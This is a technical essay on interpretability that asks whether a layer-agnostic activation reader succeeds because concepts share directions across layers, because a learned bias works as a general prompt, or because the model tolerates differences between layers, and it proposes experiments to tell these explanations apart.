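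Gong and colleagues also swapped concepts, and the models' answers shifted towards those that fit the replacement. Pepper and colleagues' topic vectors would allow a similar test with *The Republic*. One could subtract the vector for Plato from the activations, add the one for Machiavelli, and see whether the answer changes from "Athens" to "Florence". The vector for Machiavelli may raise the probability of "Florence" by simple association, so one should also try the same swap on "The author of the novel The Republic wrote in the language of". If the model now answers "Italian" there and "Florence" to the original question, it is probably using the author's identity to work out the answer.

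## What the results show about how concepts are spread across depth

An adapter that applies one scale and one bias to vectors from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B describes them about as well as 32 separate adapters do. There are at least three explanations, and they imply different things about the network:

- Shared directions: a concept has roughly the same direction at every layer, so a method that reads it at one layer can read it at the others.
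- A general prompt: the bias vector works like an instruction to write a description, and the same instruction helps at any depth.
- A tolerant model: directions change with depth, but the frozen model that receives the vectors can make sense of them anyway.

Pepper and colleagues lean towards the interpretation that directions keep much the same meaning from layer to layer, but they add that a general prompt could also explain the result. A tolerant model is another possible explanation.

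### The case for each explanation

The best argument for shared directions is the adapter's simplicity. It computes αh + b, so it can't convert layer 25's representations into layer 5's. If the two layers represented concepts in unrelated ways, the frozen model would probably decode one layer much better than the other. Shared directions are also plausible because a vector in the residual stream keeps its direction until some layer changes it. If layers do share directions, people could also move probes between them.

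But the adapter's simplicity also supports the idea that it learns a general prompt. The bias makes up 4,096 of the adapter's 4,097 learned numbers and is the same for every input. An instruction such as "write a short description of a feature" doesn't need to mention a layer. If the adapter learns little else, 32 separate adapters and one pooled adapter will learn nearly the same thing, and we should expect a tie. We would then learn little from it about the residual stream that we didn't already know from untrained injection.

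A tolerant model could work in two ways. It might infer roughly which depth a vector comes from and interpret it accordingly. Alternatively, the vector might persist until it reaches the layers that normally read such vectors. A vector injected at layer 0 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so one from layer 25 may still be there when the model gets to layer 25. Later tokens can attend to the placeholder at every layer, so the information can reach the description from there. In this second case, the model doesn't need to infer the vector's depth, and a concept could have a different direction at each layer. This would also help explain why injection needs a fairly long vector, since a short one would be swamped before it reached the layer it came from.

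### What the bias can explain

The main evidence for a general prompt is that adding the bias accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement in loss. That share depends on the order in which one adds the parts, so it doesn't mean the vector contributes only the other 15%.

Suppose a vector contains the topic, but the model only uses it once the bias has prompted it to write a description. If the bias is added last, the whole improvement will be attributed to it, including the part that depends on the vector. On the Llama Scope features, the loss is 4.543 with a scale alone and 1.787 with a scale and a bias. If an adapter with only a bias had a loss of 3.0 (a made-up figure, since nobody has reported the real one), adding the vector would reduce the loss by 1.2, more than a third of the best adapter's total improvement.

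The outputs for a zero vector show the bias more directly, because they contain nothing else. They resemble the training descriptions in style and often in subject. The adapter trained on Goodfire features produces "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". The topic adapter for Qwen-2.5-14B outputs "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire", and random samples from it tend to be about science and history, such as Darwin and the extinction of the dinosaurs. Samples from the 7B version are mostly about music.

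A bias can help even when it steers descriptions toward the wrong sort of subject. Pepper and colleagues trained a scalar affine adapter on Wikipedia topics and not on any SAE features, yet it had a hit rate of 39.3% on Llama Scope features, compared with 30.1% for untrained injection. We would expect this if part of the bias is a general request for a description.

Pepper and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate style from content. They converted the Goodfire descriptions to capital letters, trained a scalar affine adapter on them, and described 1,000 features at six injection scales. The bias has the most influence at the smallest scale:

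| Injection scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

The capitals come from the bias, and they disappear quite abruptly as the scale increases. For 63% of the features, the descriptions were in capitals up to scale 2.1 and not at 3.4 or above. The descriptions were least accurate at scale 0.5, where the bias has the most influence, which suggests that the bias isn't the main source of the right content. The hit rate was higher at intermediate scales and fell again at large ones, where the bias is too weak. With the best description for each feature, the adapter's hit rate was 60.7%, close to the 61.8% of an adapter trained on normal capitalisation, so the style of the descriptions hardly affected their accuracy.

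A bias alone also can't account for the scalar affine adapter's 79% recall@1 on Llama-3.1-8B. An adapter that gave the same description every time could rank the right topic first for at most one of the nearly 5,000 held-out topics, a recall@1 of about 0.02%.

That result is for layer 19 only, but the pooled Qwen adapters extend the argument to other layers. Their recall@100 averaged 74–85% over the middle half of the layers. Giving the same description for every vector would score around 0.2%, since only 100 of the roughly 50,000 topics can be among the hundred nearest to that description. The content must therefore still be readable in vectors from many different layers.

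A general prompt can explain why 32 layers don't need 32 biases, but not why the frozen model can decode vectors from such different depths. That still requires either directions shared across layers or a model that tolerates differences between them.

### One reader doesn't imply one direction

A reader that works at every layer doesn't show that each concept has the same direction at every layer, because the reader can give the same description for very different vectors. For example, the tokens for "dog" and "chien" have different embeddings, but a language model that knows French can explain that both refer to the same animal. The reader might likewise treat the layer 5 and layer 25 directions for "dog" as synonyms.

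The comparison on Llama Scope features shows only that one adapter can work for every layer. Each layer has its own SAE with its own features, and Pepper and colleagues didn't match features between layers. The pooled adapter may have described a feature for event listeners at layer 19 and one for French text at layer 5. Both successes would count towards its hit rate, but they wouldn't show whether event listeners have the same direction at both layers.

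Different layers may have few features in common. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) notes that features in early layers tend to be low-level, such as those for words that start with certain letters, while features in later layers are usually more abstract and guide the model's behaviour. A decoder could do well on every layer even if no concept appeared at more than a few of them.

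The Qwen experiment comes closer, since it uses vectors for the same topics at every pooled layer. But its adapters are full matrices, which can map two different directions for one topic to the same output.

### How much directions change

The best evidence about shared directions comes from studies that build a vector for the same concept at several layers and compare the vectors. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for risk-taking in Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the comparison between one adapter and 32. They built steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to change what it does. They used nine methods, most of which subtract the average activation for cautious prompts from the average for risk-seeking ones.

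They then compared each vector with its versions at other middle layers. The cosine similarity was about 0.5 for layers two apart and close to chance for layers eight apart. This happened in all four models they tested, which have 28 to 34 layers. If the directions in a Llama SAE behave like these, shared directions can't explain how one adapter works across 32 layers.

One method was an exception, with vectors from layers 14 to 16 apart still having a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.5. It averages activations over the model's own responses, whereas most of the others use the last token of the prompt. The activation at that token may contain a lot of information about what the model is about to write, and this information probably changes quickly with depth. Averaging over a whole response might preserve more of the model's lasting disposition. If so, the topic vectors of Pepper and colleagues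 should also change considerably between layers, since they come from the last token of a prompt.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that the vectors changed direction with depth, but the relations between them were much more stable. For example, vectors that altered the model's risk-taking behaviour stayed nearly orthogonal to those that altered its self-description at every depth. The kinds of method used to produce two vectors explained 60% of the variation in how similar they were at a given layer, and adding depth explained only another 4.5%.

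However, stable relations don't directly help a layer-agnostic reader that receives a single vector. Knowing that "cat" is close to "dog" at every layer is useful when there are several vectors from the same layer to compare.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports similar changes of direction for 17 concepts in 29 models. For each concept, Henry measured how well each layer separates sentences that express it from matched sentences that don't, and divided the network into regions around the peaks in this separation. The cosine between the concept's directions at the start and end of the main region averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 pairs of concept and model. Estimation noise doesn't seem to be the cause, since Henry estimates that noise alone would produce a cosine of 0.970.

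I would give this result less weight than the number of models tested would normally justify. Henry is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, and its second version withdraws several claims from the first and reverses the conclusion of one control. The regions also tend to begin where separation is low, so the first direction may come from a layer where the concept is barely present. Still, the result agrees with the steering vector results.

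A low cosine between layers can also arise without any rotation. Suppose a concept's early direction has length 1 and stays exactly as it was, while later layers add related information at right angles to it, with a length of 3.4. The cosine between the early and late vectors is then

1/√(1 + 3.4²) ≈ 0.28

That is about what Henry measured, even though the original direction is still fully present. A reader that uses that direction might work well at the later layer.

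Applying an early probe to late activations can help distinguish these cases. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* did this and found poor transfer between the two halves of the network. It measured transfer with a correlation, which is unaffected by a constant shift or change of scale, so neither can explain the poor result. The result looks more like a real change in how the model represents preferences. But the same study found high similarity across about 30 late layers, so the representation doesn't change steadily with depth, and the risk-taking vectors may be unusually unstable.

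### Features that keep their direction

Some features seem to persist across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched SAE features between layers and compared their automatic descriptions to test whether a feature that keeps its direction also keeps its meaning. The average description similarity was 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs with weakly similar directions. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

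This is good evidence that the same direction can mean the same thing at two layers. But the most persistent pairs were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, especially names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", and the examples come from layers 5 and 6. A token's identity enters the network at the embedding, and later layers may leave it largely unchanged. We can't assume the same of an abstract topic that the model has to compute from a whole sentence.

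*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* also cites earlier work as finding that most residual-stream features remain relatively unchanged across layers. This seems to contradict the results on steering vectors. Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of features studied, since many SAE features describe individual tokens. The distance between layers also matters, because a feature can change very little from one layer to the next and still point in a different direction ten layers later.

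Matching features by direction can also hide rotation, because a concept that has rotated will look like two unrelated features, and only stable concepts will appear as matches. Matching features by the texts that activate them avoids this problem. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with crosscoders and found substantial drift.

Comparing whole activations is even less informative. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that the first layer's activations have very low cosine similarity to what comes before, and that similarity from layer to layer is fairly stable after that. The paper suggests that this is why injecting a vector after the second layer works better than replacing a token embedding, because the stream may by then be in the right "basis" for the vector.

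This is a hypothesis, and the explanation may be more mundane. If the first layer adds a vector five times as long as the embedding and at right angles to it, the cosine between the activations before and after is 1/√26, or about 0.2, even though the embedding's direction hasn't changed. The adapters of Pepper and colleagues also inject at the embedding and work well on Llama, so the break can't be much of a barrier in that model.

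The stable similarity after the first layer isn't strong evidence for shared directions either. Activations share a large component regardless of topic, which can keep their cosine similarity high even while the part that represents the topic rotates between layers. Steering vectors and contrastive vectors are a better test because they contain little of this shared component.

### What happens when layers change places

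If the frozen model is tolerant, its layers should be able to process vectors they don't normally receive. Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones tests something close to this, and models keep 72–95% of their prediction accuracy afterwards, according to a result cited in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026).

*No Free Swap* (2026) measures how much GPT-2-Medium's predictions change, in KL divergence, when two of its 24 layers are swapped. Swapping layers 4 and 5 had almost no effect, with an average divergence of 0.036. Layers 3 to 12 were roughly interchangeable, although the divergence rose with the distance between the swapped layers. Any swap involving the first or last layer gave a divergence above 2.0.

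These results fit a tolerant model for vectors from the middle of the network, at least over short distances. They also fit shared directions within that range, because layers that read the same directions should be easy to swap. They don't fit a completely uniform code from the first layer to the last.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the swap results. First, a model can survive a swap because the layer wasn't contributing much, which tells us nothing about whether the layer could use its new input. The deletion results make this a serious possibility. Second, an adapter that injects a layer 25 vector at layer 0 moves it much further than a swap of neighbouring layers does, and the vector has to pass through the first layer, one of the hardest to swap in GPT-2-Medium. The hypothesis that the vector is used only once it reaches its own depth requires less tolerance of unfamiliar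 input, because the early layers would only have to leave the vector mostly unchanged.

### Layers also differ in what they contain

Even if each concept had the same direction at every layer, some layers would still be better to read than others. The direction for Plato, for example, might not appear in the activations until halfway through the model, because the model needs the earlier layers to compute that Plato is relevant.

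Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the output of every layer as a representation of text on 32 classification, grouping and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for transformers such as Llama 3 and Pythia, and for Mamba, which has a different architecture.

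The results suggest that middle layers are a compromise between early layers, which retain a lot of irrelevant detail, and the last layers, which can become too specialised for predicting the next token. This would help explain why layer-agnostic readers often work best somewhere past the middle, without assuming that they are worse at handling other depths.

The paper's measures of representation quality can't tell us whether layers share directions, though. Several of them depend on the matrix K = ZZᵀ, where each row of Z is the vector for one token or text. If a layer rotated all of these vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q, we would get

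(ZQ)(ZQ)ᵀ = ZQQᵀZᵀ = ZZᵀ

so K wouldn't change. The same is true of CKA, a common measure of similarity between layers. Two layers can have a CKA of 1 and still use different directions for every concept.

Other results also suggest that layers do not all contain the same information. Bouwens found that spatial navigation and logical reasoning become readable at earlier layers than some other categories of task. The best depth also varied among the pooled Qwen adapters. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, using five neighbouring layers improved on the best single layer, with the largest gains on tasks about how two models differ.

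These results show that it matters which layer one reads, though people might conclude otherwise from a successful pooled reader. They don't refute shared directions. Reading several layers could help even if every layer encoded a concept in the same direction, because five noisy measurements of the same vector are better than one.

I think shared directions probably explain much of the success on token-like features and between nearby layers. For more abstract concepts at distant layers, a general prompt combined with a tolerant model seems a more likely explanation. I'm fairly unsure, mainly because nobody has measured both the directions and the reader's performance on the same vectors.

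### Results that would refute each explanation

The topic vectors for Qwen would be a good place to start, because the pooled training set already contains the same topics at many layers. For each topic, one can calculate the cosine between its vectors at two layers, such as 7 and 20, and compare it with the cosine between vectors for different topics at those two layers.

Topic vectors from one layer of Llama vary mostly within about 200 directions. If two layers shared those directions, the cosines between unrelated topics would have a standard deviation of about 1/√200 = 0.07, and among 50,000 topics, the closest wrong one would have a cosine of about 0.3 by chance. A cosine of 0.3 for the right topic would therefore be well above average but too low to identify it reliably.

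If the cosines are low, the next step is to fit a rotation Q on half of the topics, choosing it to minimise

Σ ‖Q v(t, 7) − v(t, 20)‖²

where v(t, ℓ) is the vector for topic t at layer ℓ and the sum runs over those topics, and then to compare the rotated vectors on the other half. High cosines after rotation would mean that the two layers represent much the same information in different directions. Low cosines would suggest that the layers contain different information about each topic, or that the relation between them is more complicated than a rotation.

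Similar experiments could rule out the other explanations:

| Explanation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Shared directions | The same topic's vectors at distant layers are no more similar than those of different topics, but one scalar affine adapter describes both correctly |
| A general prompt | An adapter for layer 5 gets clearly worse when one replaces its bias with the bias learned at layer 25 |
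| A tolerant model that infers the depth | Removing all information about the layer from the vectors doesn't make the descriptions worse |
| A tolerant model in which the vector waits | Descriptions of layer 25 vectors stay just as good when later tokens can't attend to the placeholder from layer 20 onwards |

Swapping the biases is better than comparing them directly, since two quite different biases might give the model the same instruction. It also needs no new training if the 32 layer-specific adapters are still available. The injection scale would need to be chosen again before each swap, because a bias of a different length would change the balance between bias and vector even if the instruction were the same.

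The attention experiment needs a control with vectors from layer 5, because blocking attention to the placeholder in the later layers might damage any description, whichever layer its vector came from. If the model doesn't use a vector until about the layer it came from, blocking should do much more damage to descriptions of layer 25 vectors than to descriptions of layer 5 vectors.
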